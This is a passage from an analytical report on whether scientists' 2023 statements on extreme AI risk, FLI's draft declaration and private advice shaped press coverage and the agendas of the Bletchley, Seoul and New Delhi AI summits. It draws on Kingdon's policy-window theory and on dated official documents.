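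At least one news agency relied heavily on the university's press release. The Bernama-dpa report of 21 May appeared in The Star as *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk, experts warn*. Ten of its 17 short paragraphs repeat or closely paraphrase the release. Its opening sentence is almost the same as the university's, but also mentions the start of the Seoul summit.

The agency also contrasted scientists with politicians. In its second paragraph, it reported that Sunak was preparing to call managing AI risks "one of the most profound responsibilities" of governments. It began the third with "However" and reported that 25 leading scientists thought governments were moving too slowly. Without the summit, there would have been no speech to contrast with the scientists' view. This is the clearest example in the coverage of a summit shaping how journalists told the story.

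Russell had said it was time to get serious about advanced AI systems, without saying who should, but in its headline the agency addressed the demand to world leaders. In the full headline, the agency also placed the experts' warning "at summit", though they had published it in a journal the day before.

The agency report mentions better-funded oversight bodies and risk assessments with enforceable consequences. It omits the demand for a third of research budgets. It also omits licensing, safety cases and the rules that would tighten automatically as AI advanced, all of which were in the press release. The Guardian, which again noted the coming summit, gave more attention to the automatic rules and so gave its readers a better idea of what was new in the *Science* version. Neither gave much space to Torr's additional comment that the benefits of AI would probably outweigh the downsides if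 people were careful.

The agency did find some disagreement among experts, unexpectedly in the interim scientific report that Bengio had chaired. Its article therefore covered his work as both a campaigner and a cautious chairman, but did not name him in either role.

### What researchers have counted

The reprints and agency stories show that the statements reached people in many countries, but not how much the timing added. Nobody seems to have published a count of the stories about any of the three statements, let alone compared it with the count for a similar statement in a quiet week. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version published in *Science*, has 232 citations in the Scopus database, according to a university's page for the paper. That is weak evidence about the effect of timing, because scholars cite papers for years and care little about the day of release.

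Several studies of AI coverage end shortly before the Bletchley summit, too early to show how the press reported it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after the chatbot's release. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* followed three newspapers until September 2023. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) stopped on 25 October 2023, one day after the consensus paper appeared. Of the 74 opinion pieces about AI it identified in Swedish newspapers, academics wrote 31 and politicians wrote 14.

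These figures are still useful as a baseline. Risk was already a common theme in the news, and professors in Sweden were already appearing in the press more often than politicians. Some of the October coverage would probably have come without a summit.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to sort 16,312 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that described negative effects of AI. About half dealt with harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception. Existential risks appeared in only 7.24 per cent of the articles, and in 9.0 per cent of the European ones, even though the period included both summits and several famous warnings.

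Allaham and colleagues reported averages for the whole period, so a one-week burst of stories would not show up. They could download only about 26 per cent of the articles they had selected, mainly because of paywalls, registration pages and missing content. The Financial Times charges for most of its journalism, so its report on the Ditchley statement may well be among the missing articles.

A better test would not be very difficult. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles about AI risks, 2,114 of them British, so large enough collections exist. A researcher could count the stories about each statement timed to a summit in the week after its release, then do the same for the extinction statement of May 2023 and the Beijing and Venice statements of 2024, which had some of the same signatories but no summit. The comparison would be imperfect, because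 the heads of three AI companies signed the extinction statement, but it would give at least a rough idea of how much a summit adds to press coverage.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. It is less clear whether such headlines affect officials in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists the attention of institutions and regulators among the questions the experiments leave open.

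## Whether the statements shaped the summit agenda

Researchers cannot randomly assign ministers to read headlines, so the evidence about officials has to come from dates and documents. Political scientists have a theory about what to look for in them, which John Kingdon published in a 1984 book after studying how subjects reach the US federal government's agenda. Scholars have cited the book more than 30,000 times, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*.

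### Kingdon's policy windows

Kingdon thought policymaking involved three more or less separate processes. Officials notice some problems, perhaps after a plane crash, but never notice others. Specialists develop proposals, often years before anybody in power wants one. Politics changes through elections, shifts in the public mood or a leader's ambitions. Kingdon doubted that governments notice a problem, look for solutions and then pick the best one, in that order. A large change in policy becomes likely only when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a politician with a reason to act come together. He called such a moment a *policy window*, and people who use it to promote a favourite proposal *policy entrepreneurs*.

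Policy windows close quickly, so a proposal usually has to exist before one opens. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that most new ideas go through a long "softening", in which officials, academics and interest groups revise them until they seem feasible, affordable and acceptable. In Kingdon's words, successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

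Some policy windows open on a schedule, such as when a law is due for renewal. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested this by counting how often six issues came up in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992. The counts for all six rose and fell in fairly regular cycles, which would not have appeared if windows opened at random. Acid rain had both an annual and a half-yearly cycle. Howlett also described spillover windows, in which politicians take up an issue because they are already dealing with a related one.

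A summit with a published date is a highly predictable policy window, which makes it attractive to anyone with a statement to release. But under Kingdon's theory, a statement released in the last week is unlikely to change the agenda, because the host has already chosen the problem and officials have no time to get used to a new proposal. A late statement might still encourage delegates to discuss ideas they already know, and newer ideas might do better at the next summit. The theory also predicts that many groups will try to use the same window. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a "deluge of interest" when major legislation looks likely to pass, and the last week of October 2023 was much like that.

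Attendance at the Bletchley summit was less settled than its subject. On 26 October, the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted that Kamala Harris had confirmed her attendance only that day and that the president of the European Commission had not yet confirmed hers. A statement by famous scientists could conceivably have made it more awkward to stay away, but nobody seems to have given one as a reason for attending.

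Kingdon's theory is loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact. DeLeo and colleagues report a common complaint that scholars who apply it use the same terms but define them differently. The dates are therefore a better guide to what happened at Bletchley than the theory is.

### When each item became public

The main items on the Bletchley agenda were all public before the consensus paper. The table gives each item's earliest public appearance that can be dated with reasonable confidence.

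| Item | Earliest known public appearance | Before the consensus paper | Before the Ditchley statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Existential threats" as a subject for the prime minister | 24 May 2023, after a meeting with company heads | 153 days | 160 days |
| A summit on AI safety, including frontier systems | 7 June, government announcement | 139 days | 146 days |
| Shared understanding of risks, company safety measures and joint research | 4 September, summit objectives | 50 days | 57 days |
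| Misuse and loss of control, named together | 22 September, speech at the United Nations | 32 days | 39 days |
| A safety institute | Early October, press reports of a draft agenda | Two to three weeks | Three to four weeks |
| An expert "state of the science" report | 19 October, Bloomberg report on papers sent with the draft communique | 5 days | 12 days |

When the UK government published the summit's objectives on 4 September, it gave biosecurity as its example of a danger and did not mention losing control of AI. Later that month, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly of hacking, deepfakes, a potential loss of control and "misalignment with human objectives", according to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. UN News gives the day only as Friday, which must have been 22 September given the dates of that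 year's General Assembly debate.

The government used the same pairing in its introduction to the summit. The online version, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), is unreliable for dating the text because officials were still updating it on 31 October. But CHAI, Russell's centre, has a government copy from October on its website. At least some people close to the statements were therefore reading the official agenda that month. It is easier to show that the scientists knew what the government planned to discuss than that they put those topics on the agenda.

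The safety institute also began earlier than press reports suggest. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace it to the taskforce on AI models that Sunak's government set up with £100 million in the spring of 2023. The taskforce was originally meant partly to build up British industry. In June the government turned it towards safety and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The institute had the technical expertise that Bengio and colleagues had wanted public bodies to have, but lacked the power to act that they had also asked for.

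The "state of the science" report came closest in time to the consensus paper. Milligan and Deutsch described a British proposal for government-nominated experts from different countries to compile it every year from existing research. By 2 November the plan had changed. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier* (2023), officials gave the writing to a group of academics under Bengio and made the governments' nominees an advisory panel. The change probably gave the scientists more independence, though Bloomberg may have seen a less detailed version of the same plan.

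Bengio's appointment as chair of the report is the only part of this with no known public record before 24 October. His signature on the consensus paper may have reminded officials that he was willing to work on policy, but he was already advising the taskforce and had a Turing Award. The job also limited what he could ask for. He had just called for licences and liability, but the report was to make no policy recommendations.

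### The open letters of March and May 2023

Two letters that scientists signed in the spring of 2023 are more likely to have influenced the summit. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked developers in an open letter to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Russell signed it, and so did Hogarth, three months before he took over the taskforce. The signatories also wanted new regulators, certification and liability for harm caused by AI.

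Developers did not pause, but Ritchie and colleagues show that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a parliamentary debate. He argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. But in a white paper published that month, the government said it would be "premature" to regulate the models behind chatbots.

The second letter, on 30 May, was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Hinton signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later Sunak announced the summit. His government's press release, reprinted in Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), referred to a warning the week before from "dozens of leading experts". ITPro Today likewise dated Sunak's Washington pitch for the summit to within days of the letter.

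The consensus paper also came out eight days before the event it is usually associated with. In May, Britain had not yet publicly committed to a summit, so a statement could help prompt one. By late October, the summit had a venue, a programme and a nearly finished declaration, so there was much less the paper could change.

Even so, the May letter probably did not give Sunak the idea of a summit. He had met the same three company heads on 24 May, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) already described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on safeguards. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three urged him that month to host a summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a similar global meeting in London by the end of 2019. But that meeting was to be about the ethical use of AI, and the committee thought many of the fears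 about AI were "out of kilter with reality".

Kingdon's theory fits this history quite well. ChatGPT and the letters made the problem pressing, the proposal for a London summit was already five years old, and Sunak wanted Britain to have a global role in a technology he cared about. Without the letter, he might well have announced the same summit in June, but he would have needed another way to explain its urgency to the public. The government chose to cite the experts, which suggests that it found them useful.

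In its June announcement, the UK Government promised agreement on safety measures for the most significant risks but also left much undecided, including the date, as Reuters noted in the Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). On 24 August, the government set the summit for November and named the venue in a release that Bletchley Park (2023) reprinted. It published the objectives eleven days later. Anyone who wanted to put a new subject on the agenda had 89 days between the June announcement and the objectives, and both October statements came out well after that.

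### Could a late statement have changed the discussion?

Any case that a late statement influenced the summit depends on what people said at Bletchley rather than on what officials had planned. The Ditchley statement was released the day before the summit, which left delegates time to read it and raise it in discussion. The declaration needed every government's approval, so it would have been harder to change that late.

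Some signatories could also raise the risk of AI escaping human control at the summit itself. Several of the Chinese scientists who had signed at Ditchley attended, and one of them, Yi Zeng, chaired one of the eight roundtables on the first day. With about 150 people at the summit, attending gave a signatory much more influence than a newspaper article would have. The Ditchley signatories had also shown that Chinese and Western experts could agree on a text about this risk, which might have made other delegates less suspicious of the subject.

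The statement came too late to help bring China to the summit, though. Ritchie and colleagues recount that some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Sunak had already sent the invitation when the statement appeared, so the statement could at most have helped him defend that decision.

The best evidence about the discussion is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains short summaries of all eight roundtables. Officials discussed the summaries with the chairs and published them on 1 November. The summaries don't attribute remarks to participants or cite outside publications, so the lack of any mention of either scientific statement means little, and the ideas in the summaries are more informative.

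The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, discussed the scientists' main worry more cautiously than they had. Participants thought current systems were fairly easy to control and were unsure whether anyone could ever build one that would substantially evade human oversight. But they saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. They also considered tighter restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some frontier development, which goes well beyond anything in the Declaration.

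If the idea of a pause had a single source, it was more likely the March letter than the new paper in which Bengio and colleagues asked for governments to be able to order one. The letter's signatories had made a pause the best-known demand in AI policy seven months earlier, so a delegate would hardly have needed the paper to think of it.

In the roundtable on the scientific community's role, participants wanted AI vendors to bear the burden of proving their systems safe, and they called for "non-removable off switches". Both resemble demands in the Ditchley statement. But Collins had already made the burden-of-proof argument in the spring, and an off switch is one of the first safeguards most people would think of for a dangerous machine.

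According to the UK government's summary of the whole summit, participants discussed new tools to forecast what models will be able to do before anyone trains them. This is a less obvious match with the Ditchley demand for predictions from developers, but an interesting one because that demand was unusual. However, the description of Zeng's roundtable already listed "emerging forecasting methods" among its topics, and organisers normally write such descriptions before a meeting. A signatory may still have pressed the point, since one chaired the roundtable.

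The Ditchley demands had their best chance at Zeng's roundtable. Participants agreed that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous, and that developers should test new models in secure conditions. The signatories held similar views. But the session summary does not mention compulsory registration or red lines, the two proposals that made the Ditchley statement distinctive, and participants called for more discussion of open models.

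The other summaries are similar. The organisers listed licensing as a topic for the roundtable on national policy, but the word does not appear in the summary of participants' conclusions. Participants in the scientific roundtable wanted "lots of research" but did not suggest what share of any budget should fund it. If delegates had been arguing about the two statements, the demand for a third of research spending would probably have come up, since it was in both documents and most news reports.

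Delegates at Bletchley therefore discussed many of the scientists' concerns but few of their distinctive proposals. Kingdon's theory would predict roughly this for ideas that policymakers had no time to get used to. Zeng's chairmanship and Bengio's appointment probably mattered more than either document, and both men owed their positions mainly to work done before October. Participants also left the idea of giving voluntary commitments legal force to later meetings.

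### Did the warnings crowd out present harms?

Some researchers and campaigners objected that the summit's agenda was already too close to the scientists' concerns. A 2023 *Nature* editorial had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru saw warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who were themselves investing in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention for known problems, including misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

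Oxford academics made similar complaints after the summit, as Caroline Wood (2023) reported in *Science in Parliament*. Lulu Shi called the focus on extinction dangerous because it drew debate away from surveillance technologies that were already punishing marginalised people. Brent Mittelstadt objected that the government had effectively ignored a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation. "We know the risks that AI poses now," he said, and he asked why there was such reluctance to regulate them.

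*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection as a formal argument. According to the objection, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harm because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues reply that investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but that the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do. They add that more money for AI could also pay for work on its current problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter, so the research group is not neutral, but its point about ChatGPT seems right.

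The part about executives fits the May letter much better than the October statements, because three executives signed the letter and it asked for no particular law. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the October consensus paper, called for binding rules rather than self-regulation. A critic could fairly say that the paper gave present harms less space than future ones, but not that it was helping companies avoid regulation.

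*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess risks, gave *Nature*'s editors a different kind of answer. It argues that a sufficiently large disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is a good reason to study loss of control, but it does not settle how a government should divide a two-day meeting between an uncertain catastrophe and harm that people are already suffering.

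The three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are the most direct test of whether worrying about one kind of AI risk makes people worry less about the other. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. The May experiment happened to fall on the opening day of the Seoul summit. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

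In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the headlines raised the catastrophe ratings by 0.25 points.

The second experiment produced one result consistent with distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. With 69 preregistered hypotheses, a few chance results are to be expected. There is good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least for members of the public who have just read a handful of headlines.

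But survey participants can rate every risk highly, even though a summit only has time to discuss some of them. The critics were mainly worried about competition for officials' time, research money and invitations, which are all limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

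Three of the four Bletchley roundtables on particular risks covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on society. The government made this choice explicitly and defended it by saying it had left bias and misinformation to other bodies. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies get comparable attention from heads of government, but they rarely do.

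The October statements can hardly have caused that imbalance, because officials had chosen the focus on misuse and loss of control weeks earlier. If scientists contributed to it, they did so mainly in the spring. By the time the summit met, its scope was widening. Quartz reported that Harris called on the first day for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks. In the one roundtable on society, participants used the scientists' strongest adjective, describing AI as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Officials wrote in their summary of the summit that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

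The critics may therefore have changed the summit's emphasis more than the October statements did, although they too had allies in government. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, criticised the result, telling Wood that the Declaration had stretched "safety" into a "highly unstructured list of concerns".

Britain's four national academies took a middle position in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), welcoming the progress at Bletchley and asking for action on both immediate and longer-term risks. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, defended the summit by arguing that the alternative was "nothing at all" rather than a better event. His argument applies to people who would have cancelled the summit, but most of the critics wanted to take part in it.

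Mittelstadt's question about regulation is harder to answer, and the scientists had been asking much the same question. Sunak replied on 26 October, two days after the consensus paper appeared. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

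## What earlier and more private approaches achieved

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked Sunak for binding AI law more than six weeks before he gave that answer. On 10 September 2023, their *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* offered him and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, a complete draft declaration. FLI had organised the March letter that called for a pause in AI development.

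The scientists' October statements were late, public and fairly general, so it is hard to tell which of these features kept them from changing the Declaration. FLI's text was also public, but early and specific. Other researchers advised the British government in private, and some met Indian officials about three months before the 2026 summit in New Delhi. If lateness was the main obstacle, these attempts should have had clearer effects.

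### A declaration drafted in September

FLI published its draft 52 days before the Bletchley summit opened, 45 days before officials meant to settle the wording, and 36 days before the date on the leaked draft. Clifford and Black had begun formal talks with other countries only that week. FLI could hardly have picked a better moment, though Aguirre and Tegmark wrote that they imagined preparations were already "well under way".

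The proposed declaration has three statements of principle and five commitments, worded so that a negotiator could have pasted them into a draft. The table compares the proposal's main clauses with the leaked excerpts and the final text.

| FLI's proposal, 10 September | Leaked excerpts, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI risks have "potentially catastrophic consequences" | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
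| Governments regulate advanced AI carefully | Nothing | Countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach |
| Governments meet again every six months | Nothing, though Britain wanted this | "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" |
| More public money for safety research | Development of "scientific research" | The same, with no promise of money |
| Standards and thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
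| Compulsory independent audits before release | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | The same, with testing and evaluations added |
| Monitoring of large computing centres, limits on open-source models, adapted liability law | Nothing | Nothing |
| A working group to plan a global AI agency | Nothing | Cooperation through "existing international fora" |

Officials could have taken the word "catastrophic" from FLI, whereas both October statements came too late to be the source. But the word was common in discussions of AI risk, and the prime minister's office had already written of "existential threats" in May. An official's account, or a British draft from before 10 September, would be better evidence than the shared word.

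The proposal for meetings every six months is a more interesting match. FLI suggested holding the second summit in May 2024, and the Seoul summit took place that month. Milligan and Deutsch had reported in October that Britain wanted follow-up meetings at the same interval. Leaders' summits such as the G7's are normally annual, so six months was not the obvious choice. When the UK government set out its objectives on 4 September, it promised a "forward process" and a roadmap but did not specify an interval. Still, anyone worried about the speed of AI progress might have thought of meeting twice a year, and no official seems to have credited FLI. The interval later lengthened, with the Paris summit nine months after Seoul and the New Delhi summit a year after Paris.

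FLI also advised Britain to ask companies attending the summit for their safety plans and to share these with other governments. Leading companies published their safety policies on 27 October. Here too Britain had started earlier, since the objectives it published six days before FLI's text included measures for individual companies.

Both suggestions concerned how to run the summit, which the host could largely decide. FLI's requests for new laws and institutions were much less successful. It proposed compulsory audits, monitoring of computing power and liability more than six weeks before the drafting deadline, but governments left them out of the Declaration. The scientists demanded similar measures in October, so publishing the consensus paper a month sooner would probably not have got them into the Declaration either.

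FLI's proposal for a global agency came early but failed on its substance. In the September announcement, the British had listed the UN, the OECD, the G7 and several other bodies already working on AI, and said the summit would build on them. FLI was therefore asking the hosts to change a position they had just published. In the Declaration, the governments referred to "existing international fora" four times. FLI also urged Britain to bring forward its own AI legislation. Sunak was unwilling to do so, which made him unlikely to ask 27 other countries to legislate.

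FLI's experience is an imperfect test of lead time. Aguirre and Tegmark addressed their letter to British ministers, and other governments may never have read it, although it contained advice for China, the United States and the EU. Some officials may also have distrusted an organisation that had just campaigned for a pause. FLI itself takes a more favourable view of its influence. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), written for the New Delhi meeting, describes FLI's role at the first three summits as "significant". Because this is FLI's description of itself in a document meant to persuade the next host, it is weak evidence of influence on any particular clause.

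### Researchers inside the British government

Three days before FLI published its draft, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named Bengio to its new advisory board in its first progress report. This gave him an official way to give advice 55 days before the summit and 39 days before the date on the leaked draft. The board's other AI researcher was Paul Christiano, who had run a language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three members came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were a senior doctor and Clifford, the vice-chair.

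Bengio thus sat on a board with one of the two people in charge of the negotiations. The connection was deliberate, since the taskforce presented Clifford's appointment as a sign of coordination between its work and the summit. But according to a government press release copied by Security on Screen, the board's purpose was to "share evidence-based advice" on handling the risks of AI and using its benefits, not to help write a declaration. Nobody seems to have published minutes of the board's meetings, so there is no evidence of whether Bengio commented on the Declaration.

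The progress report also said that David Krueger, another author of the consensus paper, would help plan the taskforce's research before the summit. At least two of the paper's 24 authors were therefore working with the government in September. They may have seen no need to explain their views to British officials through a website and may have intended the paper mainly for other governments and the public.

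Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was much less famous, joined the government earliest. He interrupted a doctorate in AI to join the technology department in April 2023, about two months before Sunak announced the summit. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June to lead the taskforce, Rajkumar was the department's only researcher with experience of frontier AI. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a later profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, states that he "co-created the AI Safety Summit". Such profiles tend to be generous, and Sunak and the company heads have competing claims to the idea. But Hogarth wrote his praise before the summit, when nobody knew whether it would succeed, and it supports the general point that a junior employee could have more influence than a distinguished outsider.

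A researchers' phrase may have reached an official text through one documented route. In September 2023 the taskforce announced a partnership with ARC Evals, which became METR, and mentioned the group's tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the phrase that ministers later used in Seoul. Because a British government team was working with the people who designed these tests, a civil servant could have brought the term into the negotiations without any scientist publicly demanding it, but it is not known who introduced it.

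The clearest results of working inside government were jobs and institutions. Bengio became chair of the international scientific report, and the board stayed on to advise the new AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio was to publish the report before the next summit, with a secretariat that Britain provided. This gave him an official way to present scientific evidence to governments before they met.

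### Why private advice is hard to credit

The UK government also listened to many people outside government. In its summary of the preparations, it counted 24 events with hundreds of participants and thanked them for views that had "helped shape the conversation". This officially acknowledged their influence, but too broadly for any one participant to claim credit. Officials did not attribute opinions to named people, and they warned that a view in the summary might come from a single participant.

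The government's summary does not show whether participants influenced official plans. It records that they saw "significant benefit" in a synthesis of the global evidence on AI risks, with Britain well placed to lead it. This is close to the scientific report that Bengio later chaired. However, the government last updated the summary on 31 October, and Bloomberg had already reported the British plan for such a report on 19 October. Participants may have suggested the idea to officials, or officials may have picked out comments that supported a plan they already had. The summary also records a call for clarity on government "red lines for deployment", which could have come from a Ditchley signatory or from any company lawyer.

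On 12 October the British Academy held a private roundtable on using AI for the public good, one of four official pre-summit events. The academy wrote in its *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* that the outcomes "aim to feed directly into the Summit planning". The leaked draft communique, dated four days later, highlights the opportunities of AI in public services. But Britain had already listed AI for good among its objectives on 4 September, so the roundtable's subject probably came from the official agenda.

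Confidential advice can also work by keeping something out of a text. If an adviser persuades an official to drop a bad sentence before anyone else sees it, no leaked draft will contain that sentence. The adviser may have good reason to keep quiet, because officials are less likely to confide in people who advertise their influence. Public statements are easier to study, so researchers may overestimate their importance or underestimate that of private advice.

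### A closed meeting before the New Delhi summit

The New Delhi dialogue took place well before the summit and gave participants direct access to the host government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) organised it with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), and India's technology ministry made it an official pre-summit event. Participants included Russell, who had signed both October 2023 statements; Robert Trager, the initiative's director; and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the British prime minister.

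The meeting was closed to the public, but many officials attended. They included Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser; Abhishek Singh of the technology ministry, who also headed the IndiaAI programme; and a senior diplomat responsible for cyber policy. Trager and de Zoete met all three again during the visit, giving them better access to a summit host than most scientists could expect.

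The date of the meeting is less certain. The initiative's account is dated 14 November 2025. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025) has the same text but is dated 5 October. Neither gives the day of the meeting, but even the later date means it ended at least 94 days before the summit opened on 16 February 2026.

The organisers wrote that findings and recommendations "will feed into deliberations" on the summit's outputs. They published only a general account of the discussion, without the recommendations. Participants wanted safety and accountability alongside rapid innovation, shared standards that suited poorer countries, and attention to problems such as caste-based bias. They also discussed reskilling workers, and ended by calling for stronger multilateral cooperation.

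On 10 February, nine days before the participants adopted the declaration, officials in Brussels circulated a later draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its sections on human capital, social empowerment and social good resemble the titles of two of the dialogue's three panels, most likely because the organisers had built their panels around India's agenda rather than because the dialogue influenced the draft. These topics were among the summit's official themes, and speakers at the dialogue were already describing the host's focus on "people, planet and progress".

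The draft contains very little on safety that Russell would have recognised. One of the summit's seven themes was "Safe and trusted AI", but the corresponding section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", and neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the text. The draft does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or caste. Participants recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. They also acknowledge a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks that countries can adapt to their own needs. The commons somewhat resembles the shared standards that people at the dialogue had requested, but there is no evidence that the idea came from them.

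The final text opens in almost the same words as the draft (reproduced in Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. The February draft was a revision, so an earlier one might have contained stronger language that other governments removed.

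India's priorities and the American position are enough to explain most of this. New Delhi was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the hosts wanted to talk about economic development. Brookings observed in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) that the agenda had moved from safety towards AI adoption. It read the American endorsement of the declaration as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. A closed meeting in New Delhi was very unlikely to change American policy.

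The dialogue might have had more effect on the summit's other work. One participant, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. Carnegie India presented his interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), as a correction to the view that India had set frontier risks aside. He could plausibly have carried ideas from the dialogue to the working group, but he was already an expert on the subject and did not need the dialogue to form his opinions.

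Official status was also less exclusive than it sounds. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) describes 22 pre-summit events that ORF hosted from New York to Cape Town and expected to contribute to the leaders' declaration. The Oxford dialogue is not on the list, perhaps because ORF did not consider itself the main host. Participants at the 22 events recommended flexible governance for particular uses of AI rather than uniform rules, so an official who wanted a light approach could find plenty of experts to support it. These recommendations were closer to the declaration than anything the scientists had asked for in 2023.

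### Publicity and access to officials

Research on track II dialogues gives some reasons to prefer a private approach. Guest and colleagues recommend that participants be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. People speak more openly under that rule, and a useful proposal is less likely to become controversial because of its source. Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to choose participants with good connections to the institutions they want to influence. The Ditchley meeting was well designed by that standard, whatever its public statement achieved.

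Secrecy also has drawbacks. The organisers of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, thought confidentiality was essential. But the conferences lost credibility in the United States because a wealthy donor seemed sympathetic to communism, and President Johnson's administration avoided them for fear of political attacks. Officials may also resent private citizens who appear to be conducting foreign policy. Guest and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by inviting people from several countries and making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves.

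The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering is a counterexample. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, invited journalists and later argued that their presence had made the recommendations more legitimate. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. The scientists succeeded in public, but the rules they proposed were for their own laboratories, and the agencies they proposed them to paid for much of the research. The October 2023 signatories were asking for something much harder, because they wanted governments to impose rules on some of the world's richest companies.

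This research is a limited guide to AI summits. Much of the advice comes from handbooks on ending violent conflicts, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues. The New Delhi meeting was also closer to what diplomats call track 1.5, in which officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity, and Guest and colleagues thought there was even less research on that format.

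### Lead time and route compared

The table puts the earlier and more private approaches beside the two October statements.

| Approach | Date | Days before summit | Recipient and route | Form | Documented result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taskforce advisory board | 7 September 2023 | 55 | British government, private | Unpublished advice | Board continues at the AI Safety Institute; Bengio becomes chair of the scientific report |
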